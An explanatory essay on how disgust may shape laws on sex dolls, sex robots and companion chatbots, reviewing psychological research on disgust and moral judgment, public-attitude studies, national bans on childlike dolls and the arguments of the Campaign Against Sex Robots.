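# Sex Robot Regulation and the Role of Disgust in Technology Policy

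## What is being regulated, and how could one tell that disgust is behind a law?

Sex robots are humanlike machines that people buy for sexual use. They grew out of sex dolls, and most of the law that affects them is about dolls. Since 2015 campaigners have called for a ban on sex robots, several countries have made it a crime to own a sex doll that resembles a child, and legislators have recently begun to regulate chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Supporters of such rules usually say that the products harm children, women or the people who use them. A rival explanation is that lawmakers were disgusted by the products first and looked for a harm afterwards, if at all. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a statute doesn't record what the lawmakers felt.

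### The products

A sex doll is a humanlike figure made for sexual use, with no software or movement of its own. A sex robot is a sex doll with some movement, sensing or conversational software. Scholars still disagree about the boundaries of both categories, according to *A methodological reckoning*, a critique of research methods in the field. Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020) warn in *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* that the robots on the market have little in common with the conscious, free-willed machines that appear in science fiction and in philosophical and legal papers on the subject. Owners use both products for more than sex. About half of the doll owners in the surveys reviewed by Desbuleux and Fuss (2024) in *Child-like sex dolls* regard the doll as a partner.

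Most criminal bans target "childlike dolls," a legal category covering sex dolls that resemble a child. Adult dolls are legal in the Western countries whose laws Desbuleux and Fuss compare. The category's boundaries are unclear, and owners told researchers they did not know whether a short doll with adult features was banned.

Companion AI is a chatbot or device designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time. It does not need a body. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) distinguishes it from other conversational software by its offer of social companionship, which may be friendship, mentorship, a family relationship or a romance. Users can often choose the companion's background, persona and voice.

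### What is on sale in 2026

Sex dolls are an established product. Abyss Creations, the American company behind the RealDoll brand, was founded in 1997, and Desbuleux and Fuss put the usual price of a doll at $1,000 to $10,000.

Sex robots are much less developed. RealDoll's next models are dolls with heads that blink, talk and turn. In October 2026, twelve owners were testing them, and the company expected to charge $21,000 to $24,000 (Fullerton, *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries*, 2026). Chinese makers charge far less. Jiggly Joy released a $3,000 model in February 2026 that smiles, talks and waves, and its sales director told Business Insider that it sells about 21 a month (*We Were Promised Sex Robots by 2026. Where Are They?*, 2026). None of these machines walks. Evas Doll sells motorised legs for two of its models, but they work only while plugged in (Fullerton,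 *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs*, 2026). Another announced robot, the Model L, is due in 2027, but its pre-order button did not yet work in September 2026 (Fullerton, *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L*, 2026).

The few sales figures come from the sellers, so they cannot support an estimate of the whole market. They are consistent with the 2020 judgement by Döring and colleagues that there may be thousands of doll owners worldwide but very few robot owners.

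Some of the most advanced humanlike machines are not sold as sex robots. Realbotix, the parent company of RealDoll's maker, offers humanoids for trade fairs, hotel receptions and medical settings, and heise online found that they look deceptively similar to high-end sex robots. In November 2026 the company began taking pre-orders for armless tabletop torsos at under $12,000 (Thompson, 2026, *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*). *Rebranding sex robots* (Masterson and Robert) traces the company's shift from sex to companionship. In China, UBTech launched the U1, a full-size companion humanoid with silicone skin, priced from 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) to 990,000 yuan. Staff at the launch said that only adults may buy it (Chang, 2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*). UBTech claimed 11,000 orders before the first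 deliveries (TechNode, 2026, *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1*).

Of these products, only companion chatbots are widely used. A survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited by Business Insider, found that 72% of teenagers had tried one.

### From 2007 to 2026

Döring and colleagues supply the product dates below, and Desbuleux and Fuss the dates of the national bans.

- **2007:** David Levy publishes *Love and Sex with Robots*, predicting that sex with robots will be routine by 2050.
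- **2010:** The company TrueCompanion shows Roxxxy, a "sex robot" that probably never got past the prototype stage.
- **2015:** The Campaign Against Sex Robots launches and calls for a ban.
- **2017:** Members of the US Congress introduce the CREEPER Act, a bill against childlike dolls.
- **2018:** Abyss Creations launches its first sex robot, Harmony.
- **2019:** Australia bans childlike dolls.
- **2021:** Germany bans them in section 184l of its Criminal Code.
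- **2022:** Denmark follows.
- **2026:** California's law on companion chatbots takes effect.
- **2026:** Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rules on the German ban.

The campaign for a ban began three years before the best-known manufacturer sold a robot. Hsu found in *A Call to Ban Sex Robots*, an article on the campaign's launch, that the closest things then available were realistic dolls and sex simulation games. Objections to a product that barely exists have to rest on prediction, principle or a reaction to the idea of it, which is one reason to ask about disgust in this case in particular.

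### Disgust, fear and anger

Most modern definitions of disgust go back to the psychologist Andras Angyal, who described it as repulsion at the thought of taking something offensive into the mouth. Later researchers extended the idea well beyond food, and *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* describes the two main ways of classifying it. Paul Rozin and colleagues divide disgust into four domains: foul foods and smells, reminders of our animal bodies, unwanted contact with strangers, and breaches of social norms. Joshua Tybur and colleagues divide it into three, which researchers can measure separately: pathogen disgust at sources of infection, sexual disgust at unwanted sexual acts, and moral disgust at wrongdoing. A sex doll could plausibly provoke any of Tybur's three types.

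Fear responds to impending physical danger, whereas disgust responds to contamination and is usually less urgent. *Generalization gradients for fear and disgust in human associative learning* explains that a frightened person takes in more of the scene and a disgusted person takes in less. Disgust also hasn't adapted to modern risks. The editorial *Integrative advances in understanding and treating fears and phobias* describes a survey by Landová and colleagues that used 60 short descriptions of threats. Bodily waste and worms drew disgust, but toxic chemicals drew fear and anger. Someone's lack of disgust at a new product is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe.

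Anger is harder to separate from disgust, at least in moral matters. In *Maggots and morals*, Lee and Ellsworth argue that physical disgust resembles fear, while moral disgust resembles anger because both involve blaming a person for breaking a norm and wanting to approach and punish them. The kind of wrong involved is more useful for telling whether disgust is behind a law. In *Bodily-Moral Disgust*, Russell and Giner-Sorolla distinguish violations of norms about the body, such as incest, from other violations, such as deception or betrayal. In the research they review, bodily violations predict disgust even after controlling for anger, whereas disgust at the other violations is hard to separate from anger.

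Sex with a doll falls on the bodily side of that line. If the doll resembles a child, it also calls to mind the sexual abuse of a real child, so most people would probably feel both disgust and anger.

Anger and disgust also differ in how fully people explain them. Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Social justifications for moral emotions*, asked people why they felt anger and why they felt disgust towards paedophiles, and the reasons they gave for disgust were less elaborate. Legislators have to give reasons for a law, and if disgust provides few, they will need to find others, most obviously by appealing to harm.

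### Two grounds for a ban

The harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859), is the view that the state may restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others. Onlookers' distaste does not count as harm in this sense, nor does damage that a competent adult does only to himself.

Legal moralism is the view that conduct can be prohibited simply because it is immoral. According to Desbuleux and Fuss, Litska Strikwerda uses this reasoning to argue that childlike dolls and robots should be illegal because sex with them lacks equality and reciprocity. She would make an exception if evidence showed that they protect real children.

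Legal moralists can support a law without being disgusted by what it bans. Strikwerda's argument, for example, appeals to a principle that people can accept or reject without feeling revulsion. This makes it harder to tell whether disgust is behind a law, since a law that fails the harm principle may rest on a considered moral view.

### Five signs

Nobody can measure what members of a parliament felt, so the evidence has to come from what they said and did. Five signs would suggest that disgust, more than concern about harm, drives a rule.

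1. **Officials justify the rule in the language of revulsion.** They call the product sick or depraved and say little about who gets hurt, or how.
2. **They do not seek evidence before enactment.** They commission no study and hear no researchers, or they assert a causal link that no one has tested.
3. **The rule's scope follows resemblance and not risk.** It catches whatever looks like the offending thing and spares products that look different but carry the same danger.
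4. **Support does not shift when the evidence does.** Supporters who cited harm keep the same position, with the same confidence, after studies undercut the claim.
5. **Officials do not consider less restrictive options.** Examples are a ban on sale without a ban on possession, or an exemption for supervised research.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Legislators who lack evidence, for example, may reasonably act before the studies exist if they fear a grave harm to children. When Döring and colleagues searched the literature in August 2019, they found 29 publications on sex dolls and 98 on sex robots. Most were theoretical, and none reported an observation or experiment that used an actual doll or robot. Australia banned childlike dolls that same year, so its legislators had almost no research to consult. What a legislature does after a ban is better evidence of its motive.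 A cautious legislature would fund the missing research or set a date to review the ban, while one acting from disgust would have little reason to do either.

Disgust is harder to identify when a law targets a product for what it resembles, because the resemblance may itself create the risk. Desbuleux and Fuss point out that adult female dolls have escaped comparable bans, although they presumably sell in larger numbers and would matter more if dolls really taught men to be violent. Hsu had similarly asked why the 2015 campaign singled out robots when pornography and dating apps are open to the same complaint. But under the escalation hypothesis, using a doll lowers inhibitions and makes real abuse more likely, so it matters greatly whom the doll looks like. The normalisation argument, that a product's existence makes a wrong more socially acceptable, depends on resemblance even more directly.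 A rule that covered Realbotix's receptionist robots because they look like sex robots would be easier to judge, since it would be based on appearance alone.

A person who thinks the conduct is wrong in itself would be expected to support a law against it whatever the evidence. Strikwerda, by contrast, says what evidence would change her conclusion. Legislators may skip milder alternatives out of haste, or because they doubt that anyone could enforce them. Some countries have stopped short of a full ban. Britain, for example, outlawed the import and sale of childlike dolls but not their possession, according to Desbuleux and Fuss in 2024.

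Expressions of revulsion may be the least reliable evidence that disgust is behind a law, although they look like the most direct. The official reasons for the bans, which Desbuleux and Fuss sort into protecting children from abuse, preventing the normalisation of abuse, and protecting public morals, contain no open appeal to disgust. The word "disgust" can also mislead. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) concluded that people often use it to express anger or plain dislike. Across 40 scenarios, ratings of immorality correlated most closely with anger. Once the team had allowed for anger, the correlation with disgust fell to 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a second study, scenarios that implied a source of infection, such as blood, were associated with disgust, but those without one rarely were, however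 immoral they were.

That conclusion may go too far for sexual matters. Gutierrez, Giner-Sorolla and Vasiljevic, in *Just an Anger Synonym?*, found that the factors predicting when people use the word "disgusting" vary with the moral context, and research on bodily violations suggests that real disgust is common there. But Giner-Sorolla, Kupfer and Sabo (2018), in *What makes moral disgust special?*, report evidence that people also express disgust to signal their moral intentions, even when they feel a different emotion, and a politician speaking about child abuse has a strong incentive to do so.

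Proof that supporters felt disgust would not show that their rule was bad. Disgust at raw sewage may explain why a law against dumping it in rivers passed quickly, but the law is good because it prevents diseases such as cholera. For dolls and robots, too, motive and effect need separate evidence. The claim that disgust drove a particular ban is persuasive only when several of the signs appear together and precaution, haste and moral principle each explain the record less well.

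## Does disgust change moral judgments, and does it explain opposition to sex robots?

The claim that disgust produced a ban combines three claims: that people feel disgust at the product, that the disgust makes them judge its use wrong, and that this judgment leads to the law. Psychologists have studied the first two for decades, mostly through reactions to things like incest, gay couples and genetically modified food. Experiments on sex robots are few and small, so much of the argument depends on this wider research.

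### Measuring disgust

In 2009 Joshua Tybur and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures disgust sensitivity, which is how easily and how strongly a person tends to feel disgust. They distinguish pathogen, sexual and moral disgust, and the questionnaire has seven items for each. People rate every item from 1 (not at all disgusting) to 7 (very disgusting). *Moral psychology of sex robots* (Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues, 2020) gives stepping on dog mess, hearing two strangers have sex, and shoplifting a candy bar as typical items.

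Tybur's group also has a theory of why people feel disgust at such different things. As Landy and Goodwin (2015) summarise it in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, disgust first evolved to keep people away from germs, and later also came to steer them away from unsuitable sexual partners and help groups coordinate punishment of rule-breakers. Paul Rozin and colleagues instead trace disgust to spitting out bitter, possibly poisonous food. On either theory, disgust began as a way to protect the body, but people can also feel it about conduct that endangers nobody's health.

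Separate scores are useful because each kind of disgust suggests a different objection to a sex robot. Someone high in pathogen disgust might object to a robot that strangers share but not to one that its owner keeps at home. Someone high in sexual disgust would probably dislike both.

Another common questionnaire, the 25-item Disgust Scale–Revised, covers things like vomit, shared glasses and corpses. None of its items concern sexual conduct or wrongdoing, so if its scores predict people's moral views, that can't be because its items overlap with the moral questions.

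### Disgust sensitivity and sexual morality

People who are easily disgusted judge others slightly more harshly. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. Differences in disgust sensitivity therefore account for about 5% of the differences in judgment.

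Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Intuitive Disapproval of Gays*, tested indirectly whether people who are more easily disgusted disapprove more of gay people. They told 44 students about a director whose music video had the side effect of encouraging people to kiss in public. Half read that these people were gay men, and half read only that they were couples. The researchers asked whether the director had encouraged the kissing intentionally, because people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Disgust-sensitive students rated the encouragement as more intentional when the story was about gay men, but not when it was about couples. When students were asked directly whether the kissing or the video was wrong, disgust sensitivity did not predict their answers.

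The students seem to have overruled a reaction they did not endorse. Legislators can do the same, and they have more time to do it before voting on a bill than the students had when answering a questionnaire. But they may not want to. Inbar's team notes that disgust sensitivity does appear to predict openly anti-gay attitudes among more conservative people.

For a later paper, *Disgust sensitivity selectively predicts attitudes toward groups*, Crawford, Inbar and Maloney (2014) surveyed 236 Americans about how warmly they felt towards various groups. Disgust-sensitive people were cooler towards groups that threaten traditional sexual morality, such as feminists and gay activists (a correlation of −0.17), and warmer towards groups that uphold it, such as Evangelical Christians (0.15). Disgust sensitivity did not predict overall feelings about political groups with other aims, such as campaigners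 for and against gun control. If people see sex robots as a threat to traditional sexual morality, disgust-sensitive people should be cooler towards them too, with a correlation about as weak.

These correlations can't show that disgust causes the judgment. Landy and Goodwin point out that the influence could run the other way, because a strict person may notice body odour or uncollected dog mess more often and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism could also produce both the disgust and the judgment. In *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza report that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity also predicts judgments unrelated to morality. The questionnaires may partly measure a general tendency to react strongly.

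### Condemning what harms nobody

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt contributed most to the idea that people feel disgust first and find reasons afterwards. In 1993, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people about disgusting acts that hurt no one, such as a family eating its own dog after it had died. Participants treated the acts as moral wrongs, not just breaches of custom. In a later example, an adult brother and sister have consensual sex. Most people condemn them, struggle to say why, and keep condemning them after an interviewer has ruled out pregnancy and other harms. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. On his account, a flash of revulsion produces the verdict, and people then look for reasons to defend it.

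If Haidt is right, the harms that politicians cite in support of a ban may be rationalisations, even when the politicians are sincere. But his conclusion requires that people believe the story's claim that the siblings will come to no harm. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that many participants did not believe it. People who doubt that claim have a reason to keep objecting, whether or not it is a good one.

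Landy and Goodwin describe two earlier experiments by Royzman and colleagues that also support harm over disgust as an explanation of moral judgments. In one, participants considered a dilemma in which a person could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their views about the right choice followed their beliefs about which option would cause less harm, not whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. In the other, participants judged a dinner guest who spits into a napkin. Whether they thought somebody was "negatively affected" predicted their verdict better than how disgusting they found the act.

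The same problem arises with dolls and robots. A person who still wants a ban after hearing that no study has found harm may be dumbfounded, or may think the studies have missed something.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

The clearest way to test whether disgust causes harsher moral judgments is to induce it with something unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. This is called incidental disgust. If people exposed to the smell condemn a lie or a theft more severely than people who aren't, the disgust must have caused the difference.

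Several well-known experiments seemed to show that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, and those people judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained it. Simone Schnall and colleagues got similar results with a foul-smelling spray and, among people who pay close attention to their own bodies, with a filthy desk. Kendall Eskine and colleagues used a bitter drink and reported one of the largest effects.

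Landy and Goodwin gathered all the experiments they could find, published and unpublished, on whether incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher. Across fifty experiments, disgust made judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The average effect was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favored positive results and researchers often didn't publish null results. Using a standard statistical correction, Landy and Goodwin estimated that ten results were missing from the published record. Filling those in reduced the effect to −0.01, which is effectively zero.

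Even 0.11 is probably too high. One popular method was to show a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet, and viewers may have disapproved of the addict as well as felt sick. People seated at a dirty desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. This disapproval or annoyance could affect the next judgment even if disgust did not. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

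They also found that incidental disgust had no larger effect on judgments about bodily and sexual purity than on other judgments, although most theories would predict a larger effect there. Tastes and smells had clearly stronger effects than pictures, which made the bitter-drink experiment worth repeating. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* with 1,137 participants in 11 separate samples, compared with 57 participants in the original. The pooled effects were smaller than the original effect and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

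There is weak evidence for the stronger claim that disgust can make people condemn acts with no moral content. Across thirteen experiments, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations, but the unpublished ones again showed no reliable effect.

Overall, disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, has little or no effect on moral judgment. But someone disgusted by a sex robot is reacting to the robot itself, and experiments with smells cannot rule out that this reaction shapes their moral judgment. That effect is also much harder to test, because anything that makes a robot more disgusting is likely to change what people believe about its users and its dangers.

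### Absolute opposition to genetically modified food

Some people want something prohibited regardless of its benefits and however small its risks. Psychologists call this absolute opposition, and it matters for technology policy because evidence of safety is unlikely to change these people's minds.

The best-known measurement comes from *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016), which surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. It counted people as absolute opponents if they opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals and agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 64% were opponents, and 71% of those opponents (about 46% of all 803) were absolute opponents.

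Participants also read short stories about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Both disgust and anger distinguished absolute opponents from supporters, but only disgust distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents.

The team also asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins. Of the consistent respondents, 72% were absolute opponents, and anger, not disgust, distinguished them from milder opponents. So refusing to weigh costs and benefits is not in itself a sign of disgust, and a campaigner who would ban sex robots regardless of the evidence may be angry rather than disgusted.

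The most contested part of the study is how far disgust drives demand for regulation. Disgust at modified food correlated with support for legal restrictions at 0.36. After the researchers allowed for people's trust in institutions and their beliefs about risks and benefits, disgust had a standardised coefficient of 0.12, compared with 0.55 for perceived risk. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) calculated that perceived harm explained 30 times more of the variation in absolute opponents' moral judgments than disgust did, and that disgust did not reliably explain any of it after they allowed for harm and anger.

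The original team rejected that calculation. It had also argued that disgust may make a food seem risky, so holding perceived risk constant leaves out part of disgust's effect. When Scott and colleagues fitted a model that included this indirect effect, the total effect of disgust on support for restrictions rose to 0.34. But the model assumes that disgust influences perceived risk, and a survey taken at one moment can't confirm that. People who think a food is dangerous may well find it disgusting for that reason.

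Critics have also questioned whether the survey measured absolutism or disgust at all. Gray and Schein call the position "empty absolutism", since respondents give up nothing by ticking a box about a hypothetical case. Scott and colleagues concede that many opponents probably eat modified corn and soy, perhaps without knowing it, and that in earlier research people gave up supposedly absolute values when given a strong enough argument. Other critics maintain that people mostly feel worry and suspicion about modified food, and describe these feelings as disgust if the word appears in a questionnaire.

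It is still unclear whether arguments can shift absolute opponents. In a pilot with 355 people, 35% of those who answered before reading ten arguments for modified food were absolute opponents, compared with 29% of those who answered afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later survey in three countries, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* by the same three researchers, found even higher rates of absolute opposition in Europe, where 87% of German opponents and 93% of French ones would prohibit the technology regardless of consequences. But in a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that opposition did respond to arguments that addressed the moral objection. If so, people who call themselves indifferent to evidence may still be open to moral arguments.

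### What people think of sex robots

In an early survey, *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?*, Scheutz and Arnold (2016) recruited 100 American adults online and asked them to rate uses and forms of sex robots from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). They did not measure disgust. The average rating was above the midpoint for all 15 uses. Replacing prostitutes scored highest, at 6.0, followed by use by disabled people. Men were more favourable than women throughout, and 40 of the 57 men said they would use such a robot, compared with 16 of the 43 women.

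Respondents cared more about what the robot looked like. They gave an average rating of 5.9 to allowing a robot in the form of an adult and 1.9 to allowing one in the form of a child, with no significant difference between men and women. Robots resembling family members (2.8) and animals (3.2) also scored low. The same respondents gave 4.4 to the use of sex robots by sex offenders, so they did not find a possible protective purpose outrageous in general. The survey had no question on whether they would accept a childlike robot for that purpose, or on why they rejected childlike robots. Either disgust or a belief that such robots endanger children would explain the answers.

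Koverola and colleagues ran two experiments in Helsinki libraries. In the first, 172 people each read one version of a story set in 2035 about a 30-year-old man on a business trip who visits a brothel. The researchers varied whether he was married and whether the brothel's workers were humans or robots that customers couldn't tell from humans. No version described a sexual act. Participants then rated the man's actions, his character and the purchase of sex in general. Those who read about robots condemned his actions and character less, by roughly half to three quarters of a point on seven-point scales. The difference for the purchase of sex in general narrowly missed statistical significance.

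The second experiment had 260 participants, added female clients, and included Tybur's disgust questionnaire. Participants again condemned the clients of robots less, this time on all three measures. Their average condemnation of the client's actions, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| Version of the story | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Married client, human worker | 4.1 | 3.7 |
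| Married client, robot | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Single client, human worker | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Single client, robot | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Participants condemned using a robot less than paying a human for sex, but the difference was small when the client was single and greater when the client was married. They also condemned a married person who used a robot more than a single person who paid a human, so they were apparently thinking about infidelity at least as much as about machines. The client's sex made little difference, except that participants judged women's characters slightly more harshly.

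Sexual disgust was the only kind of disgust that predicted condemnation overall. Each extra point on that scale went with about half a point more condemnation of the client's actions, whether the worker was human or robot. Concern for purity, measured with a separate questionnaire about moral values, had a similar effect. Concern about harm predicted condemnation in the first experiment but not in the second. Part of the result for sexual disgust may be circular, because one of the 13 statements about the client's actions was that they were disgusting.

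Koverola's team put a different finding in the paper's subtitle. People more prone to pathogen disgust condemned paid sex between humans more strongly, but not sex with an android. This is the weakest finding in the paper. People may associate sex work with disease and robots with cleanliness, but that would not explain why the relation appeared only for married clients of human workers. The relation was statistically significant on one measure (p = 0.02) and fell just short on another (p = 0.06). The researchers had set out no hypotheses in advance, and they tested three kinds of disgust against three measures of condemnation, so one result this weak could easily arise by chance and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

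The setting also limits how far the experiments apply to regulation. The story takes place in a legal brothel with strict hygiene rules, and Koverola and colleagues caution that their results mostly do not apply to a companion robot at home. They conclude that people see sex with a robot as real sex, but Scheutz and Arnold's respondents, who were not given a brothel scenario, thought it was more like masturbation.

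### Direct ratings of disgust

Madison Williams, Gabriella Petruzzello and Lucia O'Sullivan asked about disgust directly in "Gross Double Standard!", a paper in *The Journal of Sex Research*. Dolan (2025) reports in *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use* that 371 adults rated how disgusting they found a man or a woman using a sex toy, an erotic chatbot or a sex robot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sex toys drew the least disgust, chatbots more, and robots the most. Both men and women found male users more disgusting than female users, and the gap was widest for sex toys. All the average ratings were around or below the middle of the scale.

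The study did not separate pathogen, sexual and moral disgust, but the ranking suggests that germs were not the main concern. A sex toy can carry an infection and a chatbot can't, yet chatbots did not come last. People may instead be reacting to the imitation of a human partner, or to an idea of what sort of man needs such a device. The researchers suggest that people may see a man's use of these devices as a failure to find a partner, which would be closer to contempt than to fear of contamination.

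Participants in this study found robots the most disgusting of the devices, but Koverola's participants condemned using a robot less than paying a human for sex. The results are compatible because each study compared robots with something different. It is risky to describe a single public reaction to sex robots, since the reaction depends on the alternative people have in mind.

Anastasiia Grigoreva, Joshua Rottman and Arber Tasimi (2024) ran four experiments on when people blame someone who sexually assaults a sex robot, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*. In the first, with 790 participants, people blamed the attacker more when the robot seemed able to think or feel than when it was described in purely mechanical terms. Beliefs that the robot was vulnerable to harm and that it could consent accounted for the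 difference. A second experiment with 389 people gave the same result for vulnerability. In the third, 532 participants assigned less blame when the machine was a sex robot than when it was a social robot. In the fourth, 393 participants were more lenient when the attacker had paid for sex.

These judgments look like ordinary reasoning about victims, applied to a machine. They don't rule out a role for disgust, which isn't among the measures Kara-Yakoubian lists, and they concern assault, not ownership. But they show that people can object to the treatment of a sex robot because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the treatment hurts someone.

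### From feeling to law

There is reasonable evidence that people feel disgust at sex robots, though for adult robots the feeling is moderate and many people don't report it at all. Scheutz and Arnold found near-unanimous rejection of childlike robots, but none of these studies measured disgust at them. As a result, there is the least psychological evidence about the products that most criminal bans target.

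Disgust has not been shown to cause people's condemnation of sex robots. Sexual disgust predicts condemnation, but it does so equally for sex with robots and with human sex workers, which suggests a general attitude to casual or paid sex more than a reaction to the technology. Experiments on incidental disgust give little reason to think that disgust alone has much effect on moral judgments. A proper test would change how disgusting a robot seems without changing people's beliefs about harm, then measure whether their moral judgments change. None of the robot studies did this.

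There is hardly any evidence for the last step, from condemnation to law. Koverola's first experiment hints that people can disapprove of something, and be disgusted by it, without wanting the state involved. Averaged over all versions of the story, participants' agreement that the client's action was immoral was 3.3 out of 7 and that it was disgusting was 3.1, but agreement that it was punishable was only 2.3. Scott and colleagues did ask about legal restrictions, but only on food, and perceived risk predicted support for them far better than disgust did. All of the studies surveyed members of the public, but a ban also needs campaigners to demand it and legislators to vote for it.

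## What does the Campaign Against Sex Robots argue?

The best-known call for a ban came from the Campaign Against Sex Robots, which Kathleen Richardson and Erik Billing launched in September 2015. Richardson is an anthropologist of robotics at De Montfort University, and Billing is a robotics researcher at the University of Skövde in Sweden. Richardson argues that sex robots imitate prostitution, and that prostitution depends on treating a person as a thing. Her argument concerns equality, and someone could accept it without finding the robots repulsive.

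### From conscience to abolition

The Daily Dot reported that Richardson presented the argument at ETHICOMP, an academic conference on technology and ethics. In the campaign's position paper, *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson proposed following the example of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

At first the founders asked fellow researchers to "examine their own conscience" before helping anyone to build such machines. In their 2017 critique, *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg quote this appeal but complain that the founders never made clear whether they wanted a ban. Headlines said they did, but Broadly, a Vice website, reported that Richardson and Billing did not want to ban sex dolls entirely and hoped to start a debate. Yet the campaign's site called for "an organized approach against the development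 of sex robots", and in one newspaper report that November Richardson both demanded a ban and asked only that people "examine what it means" to build such machines.

Later demands were broader and more explicit. In *What's the problem with sex dolls?* (2020), an interview for Nordic Model Now!, a British group that wants to abolish prostitution, Richardson said doll companies had responded to the publicity by announcing robots built on doll bodies. By 2021 she had concluded that a sex robot is a doll with technology added. In *#133 Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, an episode of FiLiA's feminist podcast, she said dolls in the form of women and girls should be eliminated too.

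The campaign has also changed its vocabulary. It has kept its name, but the goals in the Campaign Against Sex Robots' *For the Humanity of Women and Girls* now begin with abolishing "pornbots". In *The disturbing allure of sex robots*, a review of Richardson's book on the subject, Bindel (2025) explains the reasoning that sex happens only between people, so a machine can offer pornography but not sex. Allies have since extended the argument to software. At a February 2026 event on "porn tech", Esther (2026), a policy adviser at Nordic Model Now! and a survivor of prostitution, argued in *The threat 'porn tech' poses to our shared humanity* that AI girlfriends, like sex robots, will never refuse anything, and that men who get used to this will find relationships with real women harder.

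The campaign's alliances have moved from robotics and party politics towards groups that oppose the sex industry. Its early partners included the Women's Equality Party and the campaign against killer robots, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. By August 2018 it was circulating an open letter, and the version in Feminist Current's *Open letter on the dangers of normalizing sex dolls & sex robots* listed 24 organisations, most of them feminist or opposed to prostitution and pornography. Men's groups joined later, as did an American anti-pornography organisation, which announced its support in the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Open Letter on the Dangers of Normalizing Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*. One of the campaign's current goals is to work "across the political spectrum". Richardson still leads it, with volunteers, but its page on who runs it no longer mentions Billing.

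Despite the talk of abolition, the Campaign Against Sex Robots' *Open Letter on the Dangers of Normalising Sex Dolls & Sex Robots* makes a modest formal request, urging the European Union and the UK Parliament to hold public consultations before legislating.

### Five premises

Richardson does not set the argument out formally. Danaher and colleagues reconstruct it as an analogy between robots and prostitution. Separating its factual claims from its moral ones gives five steps:

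1. Men who buy sex treat the seller as a thing, attending to their own wishes and ignoring hers. *(Empirical)*
2. Treating a person as a thing is wrong. *(Moral)*
3. Sex robots copy the relation between buyer and seller. *(Empirical)*
4. Making and using them therefore encourages men to treat real people as things, and increases the demand for human bodies instead of replacing it. *(Empirical)*
5. People ought to organise against a technology that has these effects. *(Moral)*

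Few critics dispute that it is wrong to treat people as things, but they point out that a robot isn't a person, so using it doesn't wrong it. Richardson agrees. She told Broadly that robots don't have feelings like ours and that her concern is how their development affects inequality between humans. The argument therefore depends on the three factual claims and on whether the wrong justifies a campaign.

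### Buyers and sellers

Richardson's evidence about buyers comes mainly from a 2009 interview study by Melissa Farley, Julie Bindel and Jacqueline Golding. One man interviewed compared paying for sex to "renting a girlfriend or wife", and another said he felt sorry for the women but wanted sex anyway. Richardson also cites the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's view that men on average have less empathy than women, and concludes that buying sex requires a man to switch off his empathy.

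Hancock (2020), a former associate of the campaign, makes the most direct objection. In *Should society accept sex robots?*, she says she accepted the campaign's comparison with prostitution while studying women who sold sex on the street, where she still thinks clients' lack of empathy is almost certain. She changed her mind after studying people who work indoors, through agencies or online. Many of them sell conversation and companionship as much as sex, and some webcam workers never meet a client. Danaher and colleagues also cite research finding that only a minority of clients are violent and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other.

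Hancock also objects to how campaigners treat sex workers. In her view, they portray adults who chose the work as helpless victims, confuse them with trafficking victims, and speak on their behalf. Her example is a strip club in Sheffield. Not Buying It, one of the groups that signed the campaign's letter, commissioned people to pose as clients and secretly film the dancers. The dancers marched to the town hall, some with signs reading "Rights Not Rescue", and the council renewed the club's licence.

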